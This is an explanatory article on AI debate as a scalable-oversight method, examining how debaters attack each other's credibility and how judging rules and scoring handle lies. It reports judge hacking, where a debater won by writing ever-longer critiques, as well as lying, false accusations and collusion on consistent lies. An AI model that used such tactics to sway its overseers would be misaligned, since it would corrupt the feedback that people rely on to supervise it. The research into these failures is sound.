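# Attacks on a Debater's Credibility in AI Debate, and How Protocols Keep Judges on the Disputed Claim

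## How AI debate works and what the judge decides

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who developed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), intended it mainly for training. The winning system is rewarded and the losing system is penalized, so over many debates both learn to argue in whatever way wins. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win.

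### Why supervisors need help

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This method depends on raters recognizing good outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that when they don't, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

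Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much the human supervisor can do. A person can label a photograph, so a model can imitate the labels. Few people could control a robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but it may be mistaken or lying, so somebody has to check the criticism, and then the criticism of the criticism. This regress leads to debate, in which two systems criticize each other's arguments until the remaining question is small enough for the person to decide.

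*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which an AI drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what the client wanted. But if a second AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can judge those lines quickly. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of getting accurate feedback on work that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

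### The game

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The two answers may be the same.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

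The paper illustrates the purpose of the short statements with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would choose Bob if the debate ended there. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which favors Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed from where a person would be happiest to how long a passport takes, which the judge can settle.

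The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It continues even if the judge feels sure, because the judge may be missing a relevant fact. The judge felt sure after Bob's opening answer, having forgotten about passports, and could have felt sure again after Alice's objection, having never heard of the expedited service. Debaters also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is an unnatural way for people to talk, but they are describing the end of training, when both debaters supposedly open with the best answer they have.

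Most of what matters to the choice never comes up: Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, the fact that it is February. One can picture all the possible points and counterpoints as a huge branching tree, of which the judge sees a single path. The path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters are strong, since a strong Bob would have steered towards any branch that sank Alaska. The authors compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't assess a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play to the end and count the score. (Later work turns the narrowing into an explicit rule called recursion, which starts a new round of debate about one contested part of the last.)

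In a mathematical version of the same idea, the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (roughly, fast) and outputs true or false. Alone, it computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q* and can answer only easy questions. With one helper who supplies a piece of evidence *x*, it can answer questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), "is there evidence that passes the check?", which make up the class NP. With two debaters, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), and Alice wins if she can find a statement *x* for which *H* outputs true whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game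 of Go is one such problem.

Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and it unrealistically assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The second assumption matters more here. In the proof, we can choose an *H* that evaluates the final position correctly, but we can't choose a human judge who is guaranteed to do so. A human judge also takes in more than *q*, *x* and *y*, and forms a view of Alice and Bob.

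### Lying, refuting and the judge's share of the work

Debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The reasoning is that a liar has to defend a whole false story, while an opponent who knows just as much needs to find only one flaw in it.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle around the cat's green eye. Bob claims that it shows a dog, so he can't admit that the rectangle contains a cat's eye, and says that the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to lie again to defend his first lie. Each player may also reveal one pixel to the judge and cannot fake it, which settles any dispute that has narrowed to a single pixel.

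The hope is that, if the claim holds, honesty is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. Both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The paper treats the claim as an empirical matter in any particular setting. Whether it holds also depends heavily on the judge, because a debater gains nothing from a refutation that the judge doesn't recognise.

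The judge must at least be able to decide the last small dispute correctly, which can be easier than it sounds. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first error is in a certain lemma, and the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference from premises they both accept. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing what many of the words mean. Alice can't then switch to another lemma, because she said this one contained the first error. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this. The unease is justified, because a statement can look logical but hide a flaw, and the judge then depends on the other debater to point it out.

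The judge also has to follow some rules that go against instinct. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, Bob should lose, because the game only works if attacking one point is enough. A human judge may well still believe the moving point. If the judge already accepts a false answer, the honest debater has to change the judge's mind in a few short statements. The judge's opinion also has to settle, because if every new statement flips it, the result depends on who spoke last. Asking for the judge's opinion as the debate proceeds makes this failure measurable.

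Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine these demands into an assumption they call "good human input", that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the range of questions people will actually be judging. This assumption is one of the conditions a developer would have to show were met to argue that debate had made a system safe. Shah and colleagues report a related idea from earlier work by Irving and Amanda Askell, that debate amplifies a judge's abilities only above some minimum level of ability, and that experiments with people are needed to find out who is above it.

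*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds the condition that the judge must treat what a critic says as a claim to verify, not as testimony to summarise. This bears directly on credibility, because a judge who treats Alice's statement about the passport as testimony ends up judging whether Alice is a credible debater instead of whether the passport will arrive.

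Researchers also word the judge's task differently across protocols. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", which makes the judge rule on the debaters. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability on each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, have the judge rule on whether one side's final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it. The last two tasks direct the judge to the disputed claim, but they don't control what the judge bases the decision on.

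### Who picks the answers

Irving and colleagues' original proposal doesn't force either debater to lie. Each debater chooses its own answer, so if both believe the answer is Alaska, both can say so. The proposal allows this partly to avoid training a system explicitly to deceive.

Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, rather than letting them choose. Irving and colleagues themselves recommend this for tests, because two human players who could choose might both be honest out of habit, and then the test wouldn't show how well lying works. If the honest debater (who truthfully defends the correct answer) beats every dishonest debater (who defends a wrong answer), honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead debaters to adopt it.

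Some arrangements fall in between. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must argue the opposite side. Elasky and colleagues go further by letting a critic decide whether to agree or disagree with the answer another system proposes.

Whether debaters are assigned answers or choose their own affects how much we should expect them to attack each other. A debater defending a wrong answer has no sound refutation of the right one, but it can obscure the evidence or attack the other debater. Assigning answers puts a debater in this position in every debate, which is probably more often than would happen if debaters chose. For the same reason, assigning answers is a decent stress test.

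### What researchers compare debate with

Tests of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed, for an answer that is right half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one expert advises a judge who can't check the facts. Their consultant is allowed twice the length of a single debater, so that the judge reads the same amount per round in both formats.

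Judge accuracy, the main measure, is the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Researchers can compute it only where they already know the answers, so they use questions from areas such as reading comprehension, mathematics and code as stand-ins for questions that nobody can check. Because the judge may have known the answer before the debate, accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues therefore also had judges answer without help, and they concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask the same judges for an answer before and after the debate.

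Accuracy also doesn't measure why a judge rejects an answer. A judge counts as correct whether they reject a wrong answer because of a decisive quotation or because its defender seemed shifty. Telling these cases apart requires reading the transcripts or the judges' reasons.

### Advice and reward

Debate can serve as advice for a person who reads the exchange and then makes a decision. Most experiments test this use, with people or prompted off-the-shelf models as the debaters. Debate was originally meant for training, where the judge's verdict is used to update the systems that argued. Once training is done, the developer can stop after step two and take the answer without holding a debate, on the assumption that a system trained to expect a strong opponent has learned to give answers that would hold up against one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that the theory predicts accurate supervision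 only for debaters whose training has converged, so experiments on advice are a proxy for debate as a training method.

The standard training method is self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself. Irving and colleagues favor it for the same reasons it worked in Go and chess, where the opponent is always about as good as the learner and improves along with it. Equal strength matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The researchers also foresee that both copies could become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, after which one could go back to lying and win for a while.

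In the 2026 training study, one model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model judges the debate eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. There are extra penalties for breaking format or exceeding the length limit. The judge's votes are the only signal about who argued well. The researchers use the correct answers only for measurement, because debate is meant for situations where no correct answers are available.

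The reward goes to whichever debater the judge prefers, for whatever reason. Irving and colleagues acknowledged the risk in a section headed with the remark that training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but kept the contest adversarial because the two could then collude on consistent lies. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for when a system learns to exploit the judge's biases. This happened in preliminary runs for the 2026 study, where Bob won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques until the researchers capped their length.

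Length is a crude trick, and a debater can also try to lower the judge's opinion of its opponent. In the holiday example, if the expedited service is real and Bob is right about Bali, Alice has nothing true left to say about passports, but she can still tell the judge that Bob makes things up. A credibility attack is a move like this, which gives the judge a reason to distrust the opponent rather than a reason to reject the claim.

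Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, a debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. If Alice's remark takes Alaska from 50% to 80%, her score rises from −1 to about −0.32. Her score would have risen by the same amount if she had caused that shift by proving that the passport would be late. Such a remark can be legitimate. If Bob had really invented the passport service, the judge would have been right to want to know, and Irving and colleagues tell judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes. But Alice's reward is the same whether or not Bob made it up, as long as the judge believes her.

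## Attacking the claim and attacking the debater

Suppose that the holiday debate has narrowed to one disputed claim, that the judge's passport will arrive in time for Bali. Bob says, "It will, because the expedited service takes two weeks. Alice is inventing problems." Alice could reply in at least five ways:

1. A rebuttal: "It won't arrive in time. The expedited service is taking six weeks this month."
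2. An undercutter: "Two weeks is only the processing time. It doesn't include the post."
3. An attack on conduct: "Earlier in this debate, Bob said that the service takes four weeks."
4. An attack on character: "Bob makes things up."
5. A counter-accusation: "Bob is the one who invents things. He'll say whatever helps him win."

The rebuttal gives the judge a reason to think the claim is false. It could be a lie, but it is still about passports, and Bob can answer it by pointing to the office's current waiting times. A debater who uses the undercutter accepts Bob's figure but denies that it proves his point. A judge who accepts the undercutter still doesn't know whether the passport will arrive, only that Bob hasn't shown it will.

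The judge can check the attack on conduct against the transcript. If Bob did say four weeks, at least one of his two figures is wrong, so the judge has learned something about the passport as well as about Bob. The attack on character gives the judge nothing to check, and Alice could use the same four words in a debate about a mathematical proof or a legal contract. The counter-accusation is weaker still, because both debaters could be inventing things, so it doesn't even deny what Bob said about Alice.

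Philosophers call personal attacks *ad hominem*, Latin for "against the person". *Before Name-calling* (2018) lists five common forms. An abusive attack directly targets the opponent's character, and a *tu quoque* ("you too") turns an accusation back on the accuser. The other three are charges of hypocrisy, a hidden agenda, and association with somebody disreputable.

A debater can point out a contradiction without making a personal attack. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, distinguishes two arguments that people often confuse. The first shows only that a speaker's commitments are inconsistent. The second adds that the inconsistency makes the speaker look insincere, so the speaker's argument deserves less belief. Only the second is ad hominem. Alice's remark about the four weeks is the first kind, but it would become the second if she added "so don't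 trust him".

Walton's example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child has a point if this means that the parent may not be sincere, but is mistaken if it means that the argument against smoking is worthless, since the parent may have good evidence about diseased lungs. The parent can also explain the inconsistency by saying that nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason not to start. Bob might also be able to explain his inconsistency, for example if four weeks was his figure for the standard service.

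### The credibility function

Walton also proposed a model of what happens to a speaker's arguments when somebody attacks the speaker. In his "credibility function", each speaker has a credibility rating, which the other side can lower, and the rating affects how plausible a listener should find whatever that speaker argues. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, simplify the idea to a single rule:

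Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

Here A is an argument and X is the speaker who made it. LogicalStatus(A) is 1 if A survives the rebuttals and undercutters against it, and 0 otherwise. Ethos(X) starts at 1 and falls to 0 if an attack on X's credibility succeeds.

Bob's argument about the expedited service starts at 1 × 1 = 1. If Alice's undercutter works, the argument falls to 0 × 1 = 0, but Bob's other arguments are unaffected, and he can still try to show that the post takes only a day. If the judge instead decides that Bob makes things up, the argument falls to 1 × 0 = 0, and everything else Bob has said or will say is also multiplied by zero, so even a notice from the passport office would count for nothing.

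This makes a successful credibility attack very powerful in a debate. In ordinary conversation, a listener who stops believing Bob can leave the question about the passport open. A debate judge has to pick a winner and has only Alice's arguments left, so Alice can win without saying anything that bears on when the passport will arrive.

The rule also partly explains counter-accusations. Gajewska and colleagues give the example of a 2016 US presidential debate in which Donald Trump said that Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president. Clinton could cite her record of official travel as evidence of stamina. Or she could call Trump a corrupt liar, which wouldn't show that she has stamina but would set his Ethos to 0. His accusation would then fail, and her original claim to be the right choice would stand again.

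However, if Trump's accusation has already succeeded, Clinton's Ethos is 0, so the rule rejects her counter-accusation too. If an accusation succeeds if and only if the judge accepts it, the rule implies that exactly one debater is credible, but the judge can't determine which one from the accusations. The judge needs other evidence, and could have used it without the accusations.

Walton warned against worrying too much about assigning exact numbers to credibility and plausibility. He thought the function was useful as a rough guide to whether a speaker's standing was high enough for the listener to accept their arguments. Gajewska and colleagues cite this warning as their reason for using an on-off switch, but switching credibility off still assigns it an exact number, zero, which is a drastic choice. Walton's 2010 paper gives three questions to ask about any direct attack on character.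 The third is whether the attacker wants the listener to reject the argument outright or just to give the speaker's support for it less weight. He thinks the weaker conclusion is usually better, but an on-off switch can't represent it.

The on-off rule reasonably describes how an accusation can win a political debate, which is what its designers wanted to model. But it would be bad advice for a judge who wants to know about the passport.

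### When a debater's reliability is evidence

Walton's first two questions are how well the evidence supports the accusation and whether character is relevant to the discussion. Character is clearly relevant when a court relies on a witness to tell the truth about things nobody else saw, so lawyers may legitimately attack the witness's honesty. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* argues more generally that an arguer's personal features matter when we depend on the arguer's word to accept a premise.

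Grennan (2001), in *An Argument Evaluation Procedure Incorporating Arguer Credibility*, works out how much an arguer's credibility should matter. His example is a customer at a plant nursery who asks a busy clerk whether some pansies will come back next year. The clerk says yes and rushes off. She has given no reason, but her answer is some evidence that they will, because nursery clerks usually know about plants. We would have no such grounds for believing another customer we knew nothing about.

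Let *p* be the probability that a listener gives to a statement before hearing the speaker, and let *R* be the speaker's reliability, meaning how often the speaker gets this kind of thing right. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after the speaker affirms the statement is

*pR* / [*pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*)]

If the judge starts at 50% on the passport and Bob is right 80% of the time about such things, his word takes the judge to 80%. If he is right half the time, the judge stays at 50% and might as well have flipped a coin. Grennan suggests a shortcut that people can do in their heads, *p* + (*R* − 0.5), and recommends ignoring speakers whose reliability is below 0.5. (Strictly, Bayes' theorem would treat the word of somebody who is usually wrong as evidence for the opposite, but Grennan doesn't accept a result in which testimony for a statement counts against it.)

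Grennan's procedure gives a very different answer from the multiplication rule. Suppose the judge has seen the passport office's notice and, based on it, thinks the passport is 90% likely to arrive. Alice then persuades the judge that Bob's word is no more reliable than a coin flip. Under Grennan's procedure, the judge stays at 90%, because the notice is still as reliable as it was before. Under the multiplication rule, the judge gives Bob's argument from the notice no weight. Even a fully justified attack on Bob's reliability should therefore remove only the support his word had added.

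A person's reputation may add support to an argument even when readers can see all of it. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) describes an experiment by Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who showed students and research mathematicians an informal argument that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens. Some readers were told that the argument came from Tim Gowers, a prominent mathematician, and others were given no name. Both students and researchers found the argument more persuasive with the name attached, and the difference was significant among the researchers. One participant explained that a reputable mathematician would presumably have mentioned any evidence to the contrary.

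That is a sensible reason to care who is speaking, but it is weaker in a debate. The judge doesn't have to trust Bob to mention what counts against Bali, because Alice gains by mentioning it. If Alice is competent, the judge learns more from her failure to produce a better objection than from Bob's reputation.

The debaters' reliability matters most when the judge can't check anything they say. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin toss whose result the judge never sees. Debate isn't useful here, because one debater says heads, the other says tails, and the judge can only ask who is more trustworthy.

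### Why general accusations cancel out in self-play

Even then, it has to be possible for one debater to be more trustworthy than the other. In self-play, as in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, Alice and Bob are copies of one model, so if Alice says that Bob's model is a habitual liar, the accusation applies equally to her.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses the same symmetry, but to detect overconfidence without a judge. A model debating a copy of itself has exactly a 50% chance of winning, so a model that rates its chances higher is overconfident.

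Grennan's reasoning shows why a general accusation fails when it applies equally to both debaters. Bob says that the passport will arrive and Alice says that it won't. Each is right with probability *R*, and the calculation treats their errors as independent. If the passport will arrive, the probability that Bob is right and Alice is wrong is *R*(1 − *R*). If it won't, the probability that Bob is wrong and Alice is right is (1 − *R*)*R*. These are equal, so hearing both debaters doesn't change the judge's estimate of whether the passport will arrive, whether the model is right 90% of the time or 55%. Proof that the model often lies may justify caution about everything in the debate, but it can't be a reason to prefer Alice.

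An accusation about motives fails for a similar reason. Bob and Alice both want to win because the game rewards them for it, and this would be true even if they were different models.

When experimenters assign the answers, the copies have different jobs, and the one with the wrong answer has more need to mislead. But the judge doesn't know which one that is. If Alice calls Bob the dishonest debater, she is claiming that his answer is wrong. That is what the judge is trying to find out, so Alice still has to show it.

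The debaters may also differ in whether they believe what they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that defending a false statement is lying only if the debater believes it is false. Two copies of a model presumably start with the same belief about the passport, so if they contradict each other, they can't both be sincere. In principle, a judge who could identify the insincere copy would learn something about what the model believes.

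In practice, this doesn't help Alice much, because both copies can claim to be sincere. When the researchers let models choose a side, they tended to choose the side that suited the judge's assigned persona over the side that matched their own prior beliefs, so even a free choice is poor evidence of sincerity. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality in direct comparisons, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who looked for insincerity in the writing might easily pick the wrong debater, and even a sincere model can be wrong about passports.

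Attacks on a debater's conduct are still valid. If Bob said four weeks and then two, and Alice didn't contradict herself, the transcript shows a real difference between the copies. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, debaters learn in advance that contradicting their own arguments damages their credibility, and that the judge will ignore style and rhetoric. How much a proven lie should influence the judge is a separate and harder question.

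### Different models, and judges who listen anyway

Developers could pair models from different companies, or a new model with an older one, instead of using copies. A difference in reliability would then be evidence. If Bob's model is right 90% of the time on such questions and Alice's is right 80% of the time, their contradictory statements favor Bob by 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 2.25 to 1. A judge who started at 50% should move to about 69%.

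This is a good objection to a blanket ban on considering reliability, but it gives little support to attacks on character. The figures of 90% and 80% would have to come from someone who had tested both models. Alice's opinion of Bob can't replace those tests, because she gains from rating him poorly. Even accurate figures cause a problem in training, because a judge who relies on them will favor Bob's model in disputes where it is wrong, and will reward it for its reputation instead of its argument.

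The more serious objection is that judges may respond to attacks on character whether or not they should. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* suggests that the traditional ban on personal attacks may exist because people so easily let an arguer's characteristics outweigh the argument. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured this in two experiments, the first with 439 college students and the second with 199 American adults.

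Participants read scientific claims that the researchers had invented or that would be unfamiliar, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each claim came with a scientist's name, and some also came with a criticism. The criticism could be that the study had no control group, that the scientist had fabricated data in this study or an earlier one, that the scientist was a paid consultant for the manufacturer, that the scientist's university had low standards, or that colleagues thought the scientist sloppy. Participants then rated the claim on a six-point scale, with instructions to rate the truth of the claim and not the researcher.

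In the first experiment, a flaw in the study lowered ratings by 0.63 points on average, fabrication in an earlier paper by 0.79, and the consulting work by 0.59. These three effects did not differ significantly. The remarks about the scientist's university and sloppiness lowered ratings by only 0.07 and 0.15, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, attacks on the evidence did not do more damage than purely personal ones. Fabrication in the study itself also did not do significantly more damage than fabrication in another study.

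Some of this is reasonable. The participants knew nothing about foot powder and cancer except the scientist's conclusion, which put them in the position of Grennan's customer, and a record of fraud is a good reason to doubt somebody's word. They also read the accusations as established facts, with no reply from the scientist, whereas a debate judge hears an accusation from an interested opponent and then hears the answer. The experiments therefore don't show how well "Bob makes things up" would work in a debate, though they suggest it would work better than "Bob is careless". They also give little reason to expect that a judge will ignore a debater's character just because the judge is told to rule on the claim.

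Model judges may have a similar weakness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why letting several models debate a judgment can make it less robust. A model with a dominant tone or stronger rhetoric may pull the others towards its conclusion with plausible but fallacious arguments. The paper supports this explanation with individual cases.

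The self-play argument shows why a careful judge should disregard such accusations, but the reward depends on what the actual judge does. If accusations sway the judge, training could reward aggression even though each accusation is equally true of the accuser. The two copies' accusations also might not cancel out. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found a significant bias towards the second debater when debaters took turns, and a judge with that bias might believe whoever made the last accusation.

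### How people and models answer character attacks

Gajewska and colleagues also studied how debaters respond to attacks on their character. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character and the other replied, then gave the same attacks to five models. The prompt either described the model as a generic debater or had it play the attacked candidate, with background information from Wikipedia.

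A human expert and two AI models sorted the replies into rebuttals, undercutters and "ethotic counterattacks", which are counter-accusations.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Generic debaters (average of five models) | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate (average) | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The candidates counterattacked about twice as often as the generic model debaters. The models' rates ranged from 3% for GPT 4.1 mini to 24% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, with Grok 4.1 at 23%. Having the models play a candidate changed their overall rate very little. When models counterattacked, they often became abusive.

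The researchers regard the low rate as a shortcoming and argue that safety training has made the models too polite to use a legitimate move in politics. They didn't compare the same models with and without safety training, so this explanation is a guess. Whether the low rate is a shortcoming also depends on the purpose of the debate. In the example, Clinton claimed to be the right choice for president, so her stamina and honesty were relevant, whereas Bob's stamina has no bearing on the passport. A judge trying to settle a factual claim would be better off with a debater who rarely counterattacks than with one who counterattacks as often as a presidential candidate.

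The large share of rebuttals is also only partly reassuring, because a rebuttal here is an answer to the accusation, such as Clinton citing her travel record as evidence of her stamina. Such an answer offers evidence instead of an insult, but it keeps the discussion on a candidate. The researchers had no category for replies that ignored the attack and returned to the original issue, so the percentages don't show how often that happened.

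The sorting was fairly consistent. The human expert's agreement with the two AI raters was 0.62 and 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the AI raters were GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, which had also written some of the replies.

For AI debate, the main limitation is that the study had no judge and no correct answers. It counted what the debaters said, so it can't show whether a counter-accusation would have won the debate or misled a judge. The models were also following prompts, with no reward for winning. A model that counterattacks 3% of the time when prompted to debate might do so far more often after training on thousands of debates in which counterattacking helped it win.

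## What a proven lie should cost a debater

Suppose Bob tells the judge that the passport office has promised delivery in two weeks, and Alice proves that he invented the promise. The judge now knows that Bob lied, but still doesn't know when the passport will arrive, since it might arrive in two weeks anyway.

Researchers have given judges two instructions for this situation. Under one, the judge rules on the debaters, and Bob loses because he lied. Under the other, the judge rules on the answers, and the lie counts against Bob only as far as it suggests that Bali is the wrong answer.

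### Ruling on the debaters

Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player has exposed, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. This rule would make little sense for someone using a debate to plan a holiday. In training, however, the verdict matters mainly for its effect on later debates, so leaving one question about passports unanswered is worthwhile if Bob learns to stop inventing promises.

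In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, turned this idea into an assumption for judges to make. They had spent the second half of 2019 at OpenAI running debates between people, mostly about tricky physics problems. Their judges should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never lies or misleads. If there is compelling evidence that Bob lied, then Alice must be the honest one, and Bob should lose. If Bob and Alice agree on something, the judge can treat it as true, because an honest debater wouldn't have agreed to a falsehood. (Their detailed rules are slightly stronger, and have the judge assume that exactly one debater is trying to make true claims.)

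Spotting a lie can be easier for a judge than weighing the arguments. A judge who knows little physics may struggle to weigh two arguments about a melting iceberg, but may still be able to see that a debater has lied about one detail.

The researchers admit that the assumption isn't guaranteed to be true. They argue that it can still produce honest debaters, provided that an honest debater beats every kind of dishonest debater more than half the time. For that to happen, roughly three conditions have to hold:

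1. An honest strategy exists, meaning that a debater can defend the right answer without saying anything false or misleading.
2. Opponents notice lies, and judges accept the proof.
3. Honest debaters don't make errors that a judge would punish as lies.

If these conditions hold, the best strategy must be honest. If it involved lying, a debater who faced it could switch to honesty and win more than half the time. But nobody can win more than half the time against the best strategy when both debaters have the same abilities and the same choices.

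The argument only compares honest debaters with dishonest ones. It doesn't depend on what the judge does when both debaters lie, so Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say the judge's behaviour in that case doesn't really matter for optimal play.

### Mistakes, false accusations and two liars

Each of the three conditions can fail. When statements have to be short, even an honest debater will inevitably leave some things vague. "The passport takes two weeks" could refer to processing or delivery. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues concede that, for this reason, judges can't simply rule against ambiguity. But their instruction covers misleading statements as well as lies, and Alice can easily present Bob's vagueness as an attempt to mislead.

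Detecting a lie is also different from proving it. Irving and colleagues consider letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Alice might know that Bob is lying and still fail to convince a judge who can't read activations.

Michael and colleagues had people debate about short stories the judge hadn't read. In these debates, a dishonest debater could also win by convincing the judge that the honest debater had lied. A harsh penalty for lying makes this tactic more valuable. If Alice falsely accuses Bob of lying, her accusation is itself a lie, so Bob should win if he exposes it. But this only helps him if the judge can tell which of them is lying.

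Honest debaters also make false statements. In the same experiment, some misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed like a good tactic. In 8% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, or only about two debates, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest debater. An automatic penalty would have required the judge to choose the wrong answer in those debates. The count doesn't include honest debaters who made a false statement and won anyway.

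One way to reduce the penalty for mistakes is to treat each step of the debate as the work of a separate agent with its own reward. Irving and colleagues note that the Alice who speaks seventh would then have no reason to defend a misstatement by the Alice who spoke second. However, the judge would have to assess every statement separately, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

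Debates in which both sides lie are a problem for training, even if they don't affect optimal play. Early in training, both debaters may lie constantly. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater who goes from ten lies to five may gain nothing. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues worry that the learning algorithm would then have no gradient towards honesty, meaning no series of small improvements to follow.

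A commenter on their post suggested there might be a gradient anyway, because if many debates end when one debater exposes the other's lie, whoever lies more blatantly will tend to lose first. The commenter added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points, since a cornered liar will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

Even a reliable penalty has a limit, because Bob can't lose more than the debate. Suppose he has a 30% chance of winning honestly, and 60% if he lies and Alice doesn't expose him. If exposure means certain defeat, he still gains by lying unless Alice exposes him at least half the time. Irving and colleagues recognise that a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, and that lying may be one way to do it. They suggest replacing the win or loss with a score between −1 and 1. A judge could then give Bob −0.2 for a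 narrow, honest defeat and −1 for an exposed lie, so he would have something to lose even when he was behind.

### Ruling on the answers

Michael and colleagues dropped the automatic penalty because their debaters, though skilled, weren't perfect, and because judges can't always establish whether somebody lied. They asked judges for the probability that each answer was the one the question's writer had marked as correct. Like debaters, judges earned a logarithmic score based on the probability they gave the correct answer, but they lost 0.05 for every extra round they requested. Judges scored best on average by reporting their true beliefs and stopping when they expected another round to improve their score by less than 0.05.

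Under this instruction, a lie can still matter a great deal. The judge has to work out how much, which depends on how much more common that kind of lie is among dishonest debaters than among honest ones.

Suppose that exactly one debater is defending the wrong answer and that the judge starts at 50%. Let *d* be the share of dishonest debaters who show a certain fault, and *h* the share of honest debaters who show it. If the judge finds the fault in Bob, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that he is the dishonest debater as

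*d* / (*d* + *h*)

The rates in this table are invented to show how the formula works:

| What the judge learns | Rate among dishonest debaters | Rate among honest debaters | Probability that Bob's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has accused Bob of lying | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Bob carelessly misquoted a source | 30% | 25% | about 55% |
| Bob fabricated a source | 30% | 3% | about 91% |

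The accusation gives the judge no evidence, because honest debaters are accused just as often as dishonest ones. The careless misquotation is a real fault but barely helps the judge decide between Alaska and Bali. The fabrication is strong evidence, because honest debaters rarely fabricate anything.

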